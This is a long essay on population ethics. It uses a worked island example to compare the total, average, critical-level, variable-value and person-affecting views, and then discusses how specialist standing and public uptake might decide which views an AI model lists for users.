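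Thornley objects that such ranges make neutrality "greedy", because adding supposedly neutral lives can cancel out real gains and losses to other people. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 20 and the twenty newcomers stay at level 10. L still wouldn't be worse than S if growth lowered the welfare of each of the original ten islanders from 50 to 31, and it still wouldn't be better if growth raised their welfare to 69.

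Bossert and colleagues distinguish *critical-range* utilitarianism, defined above, from *critical-band* utilitarianism, which requires a population only to be at least as good for every value of c. Other writers have often treated the two as equivalent. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 7.5, including both ends. At 7.5, S and L each score 425. The band version ranks L above S, because L is at least as good throughout the interval and better at most of it. The range version makes them incommensurable because they tie at 7.5. Stating the interval therefore doesn't always settle the verdict, but an assistant can safely leave this distinction out of an answer to the islanders.

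### Variable-value views

The total view seems most plausible when there are few people and the average view when there are many. Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) proposes principles that combine them, on the grounds that many people think population growth has more value when the population is small. Sider reports Hurka's analogy with endangered species. People will do much more to save the last few members of a species than to save the same number from a species with millions.

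The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea a precise form. Multiply average welfare by a function of population size, so that the value is Q × f(N), where

f(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1) = (1 − k^N)/(1 − k)

and k is a number between 0 and 1. The first person adds 1 to f(N), the second adds k, the third adds k², and so on. When N is small and k is close to 1, f(N) is close to N, and the view resembles the total view. As N grows, f(N) approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − k), after which only the average makes much difference. If k = 0.9, the ceiling is 10, so a population at level 1 can never score more than 10, however large it is. This is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

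The verdict on the island depends on k:

| | f(10) | f(30) | Value of S | Value of L | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.9 | 6.51 | 9.58 | 326 | 207 | S |
| k = 0.99 | 9.56 | 26.03 | 478 | 564 | L |

The switch comes at a k of about 0.971. With k = 0.9, the thirtieth person adds only about 5% as much to f(N) as the first, while with k = 0.99 they add about 75% as much. The general idea that extra people matter less as the population grows doesn't determine which k the islanders should use. The result also depends on who else has lived. If a thousand earlier islanders had lived at 50, S would win even with k = 0.99, because f(N) would already be close to its upper limit.

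Ng made the variable-value view precise, but he doesn't recommend it. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), he concludes that the total view is right for impartial comparisons, and that people may still choose to be partial when their own interests are at stake. An assistant would be wrong to cite him as a supporter of the variable-value view.

The main cost is that the view inherits the average view's problems as the population grows. Some appear in very small populations. Arrhenius takes k = 0.9 and a single person at 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so it is better to add the unhappy person. The choice described earlier, between adding twenty people at level 10 and one person at −100 to ten islanders who stay at 50, gives these results:

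| View | Add twenty people at 10 | Add one person at −100 | Better addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 700 | 400 | Twenty happy people |
| Average | 23.3 | 36.4 | One tormented person |
| Critical-level, c = 5 | 550 | 345 | Twenty happy people |
| Critical-level, c = 20 | 100 | 180 | One tormented person |
| Variable-value, k = 0.9 | 223 | 250 | One tormented person |
| Variable-value, k = 0.99 | 607 | 381 | Twenty happy people |

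Choosing a parameter that gives the more comfortable answer here doesn't solve the problem, because both views still imply the Sadistic Conclusion in some other case. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) study a wide class of views that includes all those in the table. They prove that, under a mild condition on how the views treat large populations, any of them that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

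Sider's own theory, *geometrism*, doesn't meet that condition. It ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each person less weight than the one before. It ranks people with negative welfare separately, starting with the worst off. Adding a happy person always makes things better, and the Repugnant Conclusion still doesn't follow. But the theory gives the most weight to the best off. With the same weights as in Ng's formula at k = 0.9, S beats L narrowly, by 326 to 324. If the thirty people in L shared their welfare equally, at about 21.7 each, L's value would drop from 324 to 207. Hardly anyone thinks equal sharing is bad in itself, and Sider doesn't either. He offered geometrism only to show that a compromise between the total and average views need not count adding a happy person as a loss.

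### Stating a condition the islanders can use

The advice "If you accept a critical-level view, stay as you are" is correct for an islander who sets the level at 20 but wrong for one who sets it at 5, so an assistant that lists the view this way hasn't given a usable condition. The same problem arises with variable-value views, and with average views if there were earlier islanders or the newcomers would live later.

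The assistant could give the point at which the verdict changes. For the critical-level view, it might say that, on a scale where the islanders now live at 50, L is better if a new life needs to reach only 7 to improve the world, and S is better if it needs to reach 8. But few people have an opinion about such a number, so the assistant should also describe a life at about that level and ask whether adding one would make the world better. For k, it could ask how much less the thirtieth person's life should count than the first's, and explain that S is better if the discount is steep. For the average view, it needs to say whose welfare goes into the average.

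The total view has no such parameter, but as Greaves notes, it is well defined only once someone has said where zero is. Suppose an islander thinks the assistant was too generous about what makes life worth living, and that a life it scored at 8 is really neutral. Everyone's welfare then falls by 8 on the corrected scale, so S totals 420 and L totals 410. This islander can accept the total view without reservation and still conclude that the island should stay as it is. A critical-level view with c = 8 gives the same scores, but an islander who held that view would disagree with the first about whether the newcomers' lives were slightly good for the newcomers themselves. An assistant would have to ask about that to know which view to attribute to each islander.

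## Dividing the person-affecting views

On the total, average, critical-level and variable-value views, a newcomer's welfare always helps determine which outcome is better. The simple person-affecting view in the two-view answer gives newcomers' welfare no weight. Many philosophers reject this view even though they agree that adding happy newcomers is neutral. Their alternative theories differ on miserable newcomers, on which of two children a couple should have, and even on whether the islanders may increase their population.

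### Two claims about what makes an outcome better

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces many of these theories to two claims. The *Person-Affecting Restriction* is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. *Existence Anticomparativism* is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing.

A theory that breaks the restriction can seem to treat people as just containers for welfare. The usual argument for the other claim is that if existing were better for someone, never existing would be worse for them, but there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Greaves and John Cusbert argue that this reasoning fails, so an assistant shouldn't present it as settled.

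Together, the two claims imply neutrality about new people. Suppose the islanders can add one happy newcomer at no cost to themselves. This isn't better for the ten, whose lives stay the same, and it isn't better for the newcomer, given Existence Anticomparativism. The outcome therefore isn't better under the restriction. It isn't worse either, because staying at ten wouldn't be better for anyone.

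The more plausible reading of "neutral" here is that the larger and smaller populations are incommensurable, as some populations are on a critical-range view. It can't mean that they are equally good, as Greaves explains with an argument of Broome's. The islanders could add the newcomer at level 5 or at level 100. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two results would be equally good, yet the one with the newcomer at 100 is clearly better.

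The same reasoning leads to two conclusions that many people reject. If never existing can't be better for a person either, then adding someone in torment doesn't make the outcome worse. And if a couple will have one of two different children, having the happier one isn't better, because it isn't better for either child. Many of the differences among person-affecting views concern whether to accept these conclusions or how to avoid them.

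### Eighteen happy newcomers and two miserable ones

Now suppose twenty newcomers would arrive, eighteen living at +15 and two at −10, while the original ten islanders stayed at 50. Call this outcome M, for mixed. On the total view, M is better than S by 250, since eighteen of the newcomers add 270 and the other two subtract 20.

On a purely neutral view, neither the good lives nor the bad ones count, so the islanders may choose S or M. Thornley calls such views *symmetric* and describes a case that counts against them. Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. She seems to have acted rightly, but if the welfare of those extra people doesn't matter at all, she acted wrongly, because she made existing people worse off for nothing.

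This is a reason to accept the Asymmetry, the claim that there is reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy person just because their life would be happy. If we accept the Asymmetry, the two newcomers at −10 count against M, but it doesn't settle whether the eighteen happy newcomers can make up for them.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a line of thought on which they can't. Creating a miserable person makes a victim who can complain, while declining to create a happy person leaves no victim. Two people would have a complaint in M and nobody would have one in S, so the islanders should stay as they are. The philosopher Nils Holtug drew out an extreme implication of this reading. Any long future for humanity will include some miserable people, and if the happiness of everyone else counts for nothing, it would be better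 for humanity to die out.

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, and that anyone who accepts neutrality has independent reason to deny this. His argument can be adapted to the island by adding an outcome U, in which the ten stay at 50 and the same twenty newcomers all live at 1. Compared with U, M gives eighteen people 14 units more each (252 in total) and two people 11 units less each (22 in total). If that makes M better than U, then S can be better than M only if it is also better than U. But U only adds lives worth living to S, so by neutrality S isn't better than U, and therefore it isn't better than M.

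The "greedy" neutrality that Thornley criticises in critical ranges can therefore help a defender of the Asymmetry avoid Holtug's conclusion. But the argument depends on the judgement that M is better than U. An islander who thinks that no benefit to happy people could justify making two others miserable will reject that judgement and can consistently continue to favour S.

Thomas reaches a similar result by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it, a distinction he takes from Joshua Gert. The eighteen good lives might justify choosing M despite the two bad ones, without requiring anyone to choose it. Pummer explores a view with the same structure in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, although in *Adding Happy People* he found no adequate defence of the Asymmetry.

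Thornley classifies person-affecting views by how much the happiness of new people can justify. On *very hard* views, it can't justify creating anyone miserable or making existing people worse off. On *hard* views, it can justify creating some miserable people along with the happy ones, but it can't justify any loss to people who would exist anyway. On *soft* views it can justify both, if the new lives are good enough.

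These differences affect the original choice between S and L, where each of the ten islanders would lose 5 units of welfare through growth. Hard and very hard views forbid L. Soft views never require it but may permit it, since the newcomers would have 200 units in total and the ten would lose only 50. An assistant that lists "person-affecting: stay" therefore describes only the hard views and misinforms anyone drawn to a soft one.

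Views that allow offsetting must also specify how much happiness makes up for a given amount of misery. If the two count unit for unit, the eighteen happy newcomers must each have a welfare level of about 1.1 or more to offset the two at −10. At exactly 1, their 18 units of happiness would not offset the 20 units of misery, so the islanders should stay at S.

### Why misery might count when happiness doesn't

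The appeal to victims is the most familiar defence of the Asymmetry. Melinda Roberts gives a more exact version, Variabilism, on which a loss to a person matters morally only in an outcome where that person exists. Someone who would have been happy may lose something by never existing, but that loss has no moral weight because it occurs in an outcome that doesn't contain them. A miserable person's loss counts because they exist in the outcome where it occurs. Roberts accepts that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, so she gives up one of the two claims that usually motivate person-affecting views.

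Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, attributes the difficulty of defending the Asymmetry to the view that welfare is something to promote. He thinks our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence. Promises work similarly, in that people have reason to keep the promises they make but no reason to make extra ones just so that they can keep them. Someone who creates a miserable child has failed to meet a standard, but someone who creates no one has not, just as someone who makes no promises has broken none. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, examine the account critically but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

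In *The asymmetry*, Bader also makes the value of welfare conditional on existence, and he accepts that, as a result, adding a miserable person doesn't make the outcome worse. He argues against adding such a person on grounds of consistency. A life of constant misery would be better if it lasted ten years instead of twenty, better still if it lasted five, and so on without end. Someone committed to shortening the life whenever that would improve it would have to end it before any moment at which it could exist, so for them the life could never begin. Bader concludes that nobody should start such a life. A happy life doesn't raise this problem, because shortening it would make it worse.

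For groups, Bader imagines shortening all the new lives together. In M this would remove more happiness than misery, so the islanders may choose M. Greaves objects to the underlying claim that populations of different sizes are never comparable. Suppose adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell. Because Bader takes effects on others into account, he can say there is reason not to add the person, but he can't say that the outcome would be worse.

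Jeff McMahan's 1981 paper *Problems of Population Theory* is a standard citation for the Asymmetry, which he no longer accepts in full. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he argues that we have a moral reason to create happy people, because a good life is good for the person who lives it, even if it isn't better for them than never existing. He thinks this reason is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already exists, and much weaker than the reason not to create misery.

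McMahan gives no exchange rate between new happiness and new misery, but the choice on the island would depend on it. If a unit of new happiness counted a tenth as much as a unit of new misery, the good lives in M would contribute 27 units against 20 units of misery, and there would be more reason to choose M than to avoid it. At a twentieth, they would contribute 13.5, and S would be the better choice. McMahan concedes that his view may lead to a form of the Sadistic Conclusion, because the good in a mildly happy life might not outweigh the bad in it once the bad counts for more.

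### A child at 40 or a different child at 60

Suppose two islanders are going to have one child. If they conceive now, the child will have a welfare level of 40. If they wait a few months, they will have a different child, with a welfare level of 60. Waiting seems better, but it's hard to say for whom, which is Parfit's *non-identity problem*. The child at 40 has a good life and can't complain that the parents should have waited, because then that child would never have existed.

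Narrow person-affecting views permit the couple to have either child, and wide ones require them to have the child at 60. Thornley argues against both kinds in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, and reports that a growing number of philosophers accept the narrow verdict. Roberts and David Boonin are among them. Caspar Hare, Christopher Meacham and Frick have developed wide theories.

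Meacham's theory builds on the idea that we should minimise harm, where a person's harm is how far their welfare falls short of the best they could have had. On a narrow version of this idea, neither child is harmed, because each exists in only one outcome, so the couple may choose freely. Meacham instead pairs people across outcomes, matching each person with themselves where possible and then matching as many of the remaining people as he can with someone else. The child at 40 is then paired with the child at 60 and suffers a harm of 20, so the couple should wait. In the choice between S and L, the ten islanders are paired with themselves and the newcomers with no one, so pairing makes no difference.

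Thomas sketches a wide and hard theory that is simple enough to apply by hand. For any two outcomes, it adds up three amounts:

- the change in welfare for people who exist in both outcomes;
- the change in welfare for the others, as far as their numbers match;
- the welfare of any surplus people, but only if it is negative overall.

The ten lose 50 units if the islanders grow to L, and the surplus newcomers' positive welfare doesn't count, so the islanders should stay. In M all three amounts are zero, so they may choose either outcome. The couple would have one child under either option, so there is no surplus, and the difference of 20 favours waiting.

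Narrow views are harder to defend when improving future lives makes existing people worse off. Suppose the islanders have decided to grow and must choose between a fast plan, with twenty newcomers at 10, and a slow plan, with twenty different newcomers at 30. The slow plan would leave each of the original ten 1 unit worse off. As Thomas points out, reasoning from complaints favours the fast plan in cases like this, because the ten could complain about the slow one and nobody could complain about the fast one. The same problem arises for much long-term policy, since most of what people do eventually changes who is born. The narrow verdict is less extreme when the lives at stake are bad. If the newcomers under the fast plan would be miserable, they would have complaints too, which could easily outweigh those of the ten.

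Wide views avoid these results by departing from the idea that motivated person-affecting views. Having the child at 60 isn't better for anyone, so a view that requires it is hard to reconcile with the Person-Affecting Restriction. McMahan finds it puzzling that we could have a strong reason to have the happier of two children but no reason, or only a weaker one, to have a happy child at all. A couple who have the child at 40 produce some good and a childless couple produce none, so it is odd that only the first couple have done wrong. Frick's conditional reasons suggest the reply that people who create someone become subject to a standard that doesn't apply to people who create no one.

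The word "wide" is confusing because philosophers took the terms "narrow" and "wide" from Parfit, whose wide principle is different. His principle counts coming into existence with a life worth living as a benefit, and in its total form it favours the outcome that benefits people most. On the island, it favours L by the same margin as the total view. Thornley notes that some writers call every view that satisfies the restriction "person-affecting". By that definition, even the total view qualifies if its holder thinks existing can be better for a person than never existing. An assistant that offers a "wide person-affecting view" needs to say which kind it means, because the two kinds can favour opposite choices for the islanders.

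### People alive now and people who will exist anyway

*Presentist* views count only people who exist at the time of the choice. *Necessitarian* views count only people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. In the choice between S and L, both count only the original ten. They disagree about future people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. If the same five children will be born next year whatever the islanders do, only a necessitarian counts the harm that polluting the well would do to them.

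Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism. The view implies that a future in which everyone lives in bliss is no better than one in which everyone lives in hell, if none of those people exist yet.

Necessitarian views have a different problem, which is that adding an option can reverse their ranking of two others. Suppose the island's population must grow, and the only choices are L and a variant with the same people, in which the original ten live at 46 and the newcomers at 1. All thirty people will exist either way, so everyone counts, and L is better by 650 to 480. If the population can also stay at ten, the newcomers no longer exist in every outcome, so their welfare no longer counts. The variant now ranks above L, by 460 to 450, although neither outcome has changed.

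*Actualist* views, a third group, count only the people who actually exist or will exist. Greaves objects that their verdicts depend on what people go on to do. If the couple will have the child at 40, only that child counts, so having that child is better, but if they will have the child at 60, the ranking is reversed. An assistant using such a view would have to predict the couple's decision before telling them which outcome is better.

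In the table below, "either" means both choices are permissible. The entries for the total view and Parfit's principle name the better outcome. The soft views permit L and M only if the newcomers' lives are good enough to justify the losses. Simple presentist and necessitarian views agree with the symmetric, narrow view in all three cases.

| View | S or L (growth costs the ten 5 each) | S or M (two of the twenty are miserable) | Child at 40 or different child at 60 |
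|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | L | M | 60 |
| Parfit's wide principle, total form | L | M | 60 |
| Symmetric, narrow | S | Either | Either |
| Asymmetric, very hard, narrow | S | S | Either |
| Asymmetric, hard, narrow | S | Either | Either |
| Asymmetric, hard, wide | S | Either | 60 |
| Asymmetric, soft, narrow | Either | Either | Either |
| Asymmetric, soft, wide | Either | Either | 60 |

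## Standing among philosophers

Philosophers have proposed well over a dozen views, counting variants, that the islanders could consult, which is too many for a usable answer. One way to shorten the list is to keep only views with *standing*, meaning those that philosophers who work on the subject take seriously, whether or not they hold them.

Taking a view seriously could mean holding it, thinking it a live option (one that might be correct and that a sensible person could act on), or just discussing it a lot. Philosophers can discuss a view a lot even if few of them hold it. For example, surveys of the field always list the average view, and *Population Ethics* gives it its own section but reports that it has "very little support among moral philosophers". Some well-known theories, such as Ng's variable-value formula and Sider's geometrism, don't even have their inventors' support.

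For an option list, it seems best to count the philosophers who think a view might be correct. Counting only adherents understates a view's standing when a field has many rival theories. Suppose forty specialists divide evenly among eight views, and each thinks three of the other views might also be correct. Each view then has only five adherents, but an average of twenty specialists think it might be correct. The amount of discussion overstates a view's standing, because philosophers write at length about views they reject when the mistakes are instructive. Unfortunately, most of the available evidence concerns adherents or discussion.

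### Polls

The best-known poll of philosophers' opinions is the PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists all 100 questions, which cover topics such as free will, time travel, eating animals, and whether a statue and its lump of clay are one thing or two. None of the questions is about an issue in population ethics, such as whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

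In a planning document, PhilPapers (2020) lists "Non-identity problem", a topic related to population ethics, among the ethical theory topics that the survey's organisers considered but left out. The document gives no answer options for it. The organisers wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half of the philosophers they invited would find familiar, and population ethics may not have met either requirement.

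The survey's question about normative ethics doesn't show which views respondents hold on population ethics. Its options were consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and a consequentialist could hold the total view, the average view or a critical-level view. Even a question on population ethics would have revealed little about what specialists in the field think, because respondents gave their specialisms only by broad area, such as normative ethics or applied ethics.

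There seems to be no published poll of specialists either. The philosophy news site Daily Nous has posted a notice about two philosophers' study of consensus and disagreement on ethical issues, which could help if it covers the creation of people. Until someone runs such a poll, statements like "very little support" rest on the writers' impressions of their colleagues' views. When PhilPapers asked respondents to predict the results of its 2009 survey, in an accompanying "Metasurvey", their predictions were quite inaccurate overall. People in a small field probably know one another's opinions better than that, but nobody has tested this.

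Respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey could accept, reject or lean towards each answer separately. A poll of fifty specialists on the main population-ethical views could use the same format at little expense, and would show how many reject each view as well as how many accept it. A view that few specialists reject outright is a live option even if hardly anyone holds it.

### Reference works

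With no polls available, a developer might consult introductions to the field. *Population Ethics* covers five approaches: the total view, the average view, variable-value theories, critical-level and critical-range theories, and person-affecting views. Greaves's *Population axiology* covers the same five, and neither work includes negative views.

The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the later work draws on the earlier one. *Population Ethics* takes its formulation of the Repugnant Conclusion from Greaves, quotes her on the appeal of variable-value theories, and cites her on how the total view fares against the impossibility theorems (proofs that no theory can satisfy every principle people find attractive).

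*Population Ethics* is also part of an online textbook of utilitarianism that takes a side. Chappell, one of its three authors, wrote in an online discussion that the site is not Wikipedia and does not aim for a neutral point of view. A reader had complained that the total view gets a series of defences against the Repugnant Conclusion, while person-affecting views get objections and then are presented in weaker and weaker versions. Chappell replied that defending a position at greater length is not the same as treating its rivals unfairly. That is reasonable for a textbook, but it matters to anyone who wants a neutral list of views.

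*Population Ethics* lists person-affecting views among its five approaches, but it describes any view on which a world full of flourishing lives is no better than a barren rock as "arguably too nihilistic and divorced from humanistic values to be worth taking seriously". Strict person-affecting views have this implication. A developer might therefore cite the page as evidence that person-affecting views have standing, even though it denies standing to at least the strict versions. An assistant that copied both the list and the verdicts would mention these views and then dismiss them.

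*Population Ethics* reports that utilitarians largely agree in rejecting person-affecting views, but that these views are especially common among non-consequentialists. How much support the views have therefore depends on which philosophers count as working on population ethics. They have little support among those who build theories of which outcomes are better, but should have much more if the count also includes philosophers who write about the ethics of having children, many of whom don't think in terms of better and worse outcomes.

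Reference works are good evidence of which views philosophers discuss, but weaker evidence of which views they still take seriously. A developer who uses them to judge the second needs to read how they evaluate each view, as well as check which views they cover.

### The joint statement

Philosophers seldom publish statements of what they agree on, but population ethics has one. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, brought together 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Greaves, MacAskill, Ng and Broome. They agree on three points:

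1. A theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The first point bears on option lists because a developer might adopt a rule that removes any view with a sufficiently repugnant implication. Such a rule would remove the total view first. The signatories reject that rule as applied to the Repugnant Conclusion, but they don't endorse the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. A signatory could think the conclusion counts heavily against the total view, or could reject the view on other grounds. The statement supports keeping the total view on the list unless there is another reason to remove it.

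Zuber and colleagues give several reasons for this agreement. Each signatory accepts at least one, and some reject others. One is that intuitions about enormous populations are unreliable. Another is that the impossibility theorems are arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, since avoiding it means giving up something at least as plausible. Some doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to judge the conclusion.

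Two further arguments suggest that a rule against repugnant implications would exclude much more than the total view. If the small excellent population and the vast mediocre one contain different people, a person-affecting view may give no reason to prefer the small one. Even the average view implies something similar when people are added to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people have lived at level −50. Adding ten people at level 50 raises the average to about −49.0, while adding a hundred people at level 1 raises it to about −45.4. The average view therefore favours the hundred lives barely worth living over the ten very good ones.

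The signatories also observe that theories which imply the Repugnant Conclusion might agree with theories that avoid it in every feasible choice, which would be a reason to worry less about the conclusion. The general claim is hard to accept because the total view favours L and the average view favours S in the island case, which involves only thirty people.

When Spears (2021), the economist who led the project, announced the statement on an online forum, several readers objected to the format. One said that it seemed a little like an appeal to authority, since the paper contains few new arguments. Another pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might be willing to sign the opposite statement. The same reader worried that if such papers became common, a mildly prominent academic might sign one without much thought in order to appear beside famous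 names.

Spears replied that the paper takes a substantive position, that joint statements are common in other fields, and that ordinary publishing also creates bad incentives, such as to overstate disagreements to start a career. Another defender noted that Parfit had set the field the task of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, so it was informative to learn how many leading researchers no longer accept that task. Both sides seem partly right. The statement is good evidence that a substantial group of specialists won't rule out a theory just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't show what share of specialists they are. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* has 41 citations in Scopus, but these don't show the share either, because citation counts don't distinguish supporters from critics.

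Parfit himself moved some way in this direction. Late in life he called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion is not enough to defeat a strong argument.

### The case for deferring to specialists

Suppose a developer had a good poll. It would still need a reason to let specialists decide which views go on the list. The argument might run as follows:

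1. People who have studied population ethics for years are better than others at telling which views could be correct.
2. The views they regard as live options reflect this ability.
3. The developer can't do better by judging the views itself.
4. The developer can find out which views specialists regard as live.
5. So it should list those views.

This is a weaker kind of deference than accepting what most specialists believe. It leaves the choice of view to the user.

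The first premise is open to doubt because nobody can check moral expertise against results, as they can a weather forecaster's. In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers say that one reason to poll philosophers is an interest in the sociology of philosophy. They don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. But the first premise doesn't require convergence. Specialists know which views imply the Sadistic Conclusion and which verdicts depend on a hidden parameter, and someone without this knowledge would probably draw up a worse list.

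The second premise faces the objection that the field is small and its members influence one another. Ten of the 29 signatories gave an affiliation with the University of Oxford or the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Many specialists learned the subject from Parfit's cases and still use them. If they share an error, counting more of them doesn't help much. Averaging the opinions of n people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ is only as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. For 29 people, that is about 4.4 independent opinions if the correlation is 0.2, and about 1.9 if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero.

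People who doubt that outcomes can be better or worse apart from anyone's interests have little reason to spend a career ranking populations, so specialists may also underrepresent views that start from that doubt.

One reply is that influence can make specialists' opinions more accurate as well as more correlated, if they change one another's minds with good arguments. The joint statement is mildly reassuring because its signatories reached the same conclusion for different reasons and reject some of one another's. This reply does less to answer the point about selection, since people who never entered the field had no chance to influence it.

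A third objection is that the number of people who hold a view doesn't show how good the arguments for it are. A view with one defender and an excellent argument may deserve more attention than a view that many people hold out of habit. This would be a powerful objection to using the count to decide which view is correct, but it has less force when the count only determines what the user sees, because the user can then weigh the arguments. A low threshold is also safer, because omitting a strong view may leave the user unaware that it exists, while including a weak one wastes only a few sentences. In a field of fifty people, each person is 2% of the total, so any precise cut-off would often depend on one or two opinions.

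The third premise is probably the weakest. A capable assistant can follow the arguments and may sometimes notice something specialists have overlooked. But a developer that relied on its own model's judgement would have to defend every omission on the merits, and users who disagreed would have no outside standard to appeal to.

A one-way rule mostly withstands these objections. If many specialists take a view seriously, that is a strong reason to list it. Having few who do is a much weaker reason to leave it out, because the field is small and may have neglected the view or never attracted the people who would defend it.

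### A new theory

The rule is hardest to apply to a view that specialists have had little time to consider. MacAskill's Saturation View, which Forethought published as a draft in April 2026, is a good test. The idea came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

The theory starts from a comparison between two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most standard theories imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. The resulting world would have the same population and welfare levels as Homogeneity, so the two would be equally good if only welfare levels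 matter. On theories that accept this reasoning, Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. MacAskill worries that a civilisation able to copy digital minds could act on this reasoning and fill the future with replicas of one efficient mind.

He illustrates his theory's discount for similar experiences with a simplified version, a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. The centre cell contains experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which affect only that cell. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. If a cell receives x units of positive welfare, it adds x/(x + 1) to the value of the world, an amount that approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. Negative welfare subtracts value by the same formula.

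If 12 units of welfare go in one corner, that corner and its three neighbours receive 3 units each and contribute 0.75 each, for a value of 3. Another 12 units in the same corner would raise the value only to about 3.43. Putting them in the opposite corner instead would raise it to about 5.36, with the same total welfare.

MacAskill wants the theory to solve several problems at once:

- **Copying.** Replicas of a single type can never bring the value of the grid above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.
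- **The Repugnant Conclusion.** Barely good experiences can fill only the centre cell, so no number of them is worth more than 1.
- **Tiny chances of enormous value.** Because value has a ceiling, a certain outcome worth 6 beats any gamble that offers less than a two-thirds chance of something better and otherwise nothing.
- **Infinite populations.** Every world gets a finite value, even if it contains infinitely many people.

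The second result depends on the assumption that barely good experiences occupy only a small part of the range of types. MacAskill offers some independent support for this, such as the idea that creative insight can't be only barely pleasant. He also says the assumption could simply express the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, but that gives little reason to accept it to someone who doesn't share the judgement.

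In the full theory, each experience affects only a tiny part of the range, and value grows almost in proportion to welfare until a huge number of similar experiences exist. For thirty islanders, the Saturation View would therefore give almost exactly the same results as the total view and favour L. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

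#### Early objections

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory concerns how it handles very bad worlds. If suffering also saturates, once enough of it exists, more of the same kind makes almost no difference. Adding a vast amount of suffering along with one barely good life could then improve the world. If suffering doesn't saturate, the theory avoids this result but again lets tiny chances of enormous suffering dominate decisions.

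One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that Homogeneity is better than Variety, because moving to Variety makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. Another pointed out that a life can contain every kind of joy along with enough pain to leave it barely worth living, so a vast population of such lives could still be better than a smaller, excellent one. MacAskill accepts this implication if experiences are the basic units, and says he doesn't find it repugnant.

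A third reader imagined a world where many people have already known perfect bliss but nobody has ever eaten an M&M. Giving one person the first M&M could then be better than giving bliss to any number of people whose lives are now not worth living. The draft answers that such cases arise only when astronomical numbers of near-identical experiences exist, which makes them remote but still possible.

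Other readers objected that the value of helping someone would depend on what happens in distant galaxies. They also asked why value should have a ceiling, since a curve that rises ever more slowly without limit would also give diminishing returns. MacAskill replies to the first objection that alien lives would affect that value only if they closely resembled human ones. The ceiling is harder to defend independently, since much of its appeal comes from the problems it solves.

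#### Whether a draft has standing

The Saturation View has almost no adherents. Even MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to believe it outright; he calls it the most plausible theory he knows of other than the total view, and expects to find errors in the draft. Its standing looks a little better when judged by discussion, since it quickly attracted detailed criticism, but a well-known author can expect that for almost anything he publishes. MacAskill also credits long exchanges with AI models from three companies. If AI makes new theories easy to produce, the existence of a worked-out theory will become weaker evidence that specialists take it seriously.

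It is harder to tell whether specialists regard it as a live option. MacAskill thanks Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and Bykvist, among others, for comments, which shows that good judges have read it, but not what they concluded. Reference works can't settle the question yet. *Population Ethics* dates from 2023, and a list limited to views already in textbooks will be years out of date.

An assistant could reasonably leave the Saturation View out of its answer to the islanders, because the total view leads to the same advice. But if a user asks whether a future of a trillion identical happy minds would be good, the assistant should mention the Saturation View, because most established theories imply that duplication doesn't make a future worse. It should also say that the view comes from a recent draft and has few known adherents.

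## Uptake among ordinary people

Most people who ask an assistant about having children have never read specialists in population ethics and may not share their judgements. A developer could instead choose options by *uptake*, meaning how many ordinary people hold a view or judge cases in line with it.

Someone holds the total view only if they accept it as a general principle, and few people outside philosophy have considered it. But a person can agree with the view about a particular case without accepting the principle. An islander who would rather stay at S agrees with the average view, the simple person-affecting view, a critical-level view with c = 20 and a variable-value view with k = 0.9, perhaps without having heard of any of them. Researchers have asked mostly about cases, so their results don't directly show how many people hold a view.

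The most detailed evidence comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments in the United States. The paper gives the total number of participants as 5,776, but the samples it lists add up to 4,776.

### How many happy people a world needs

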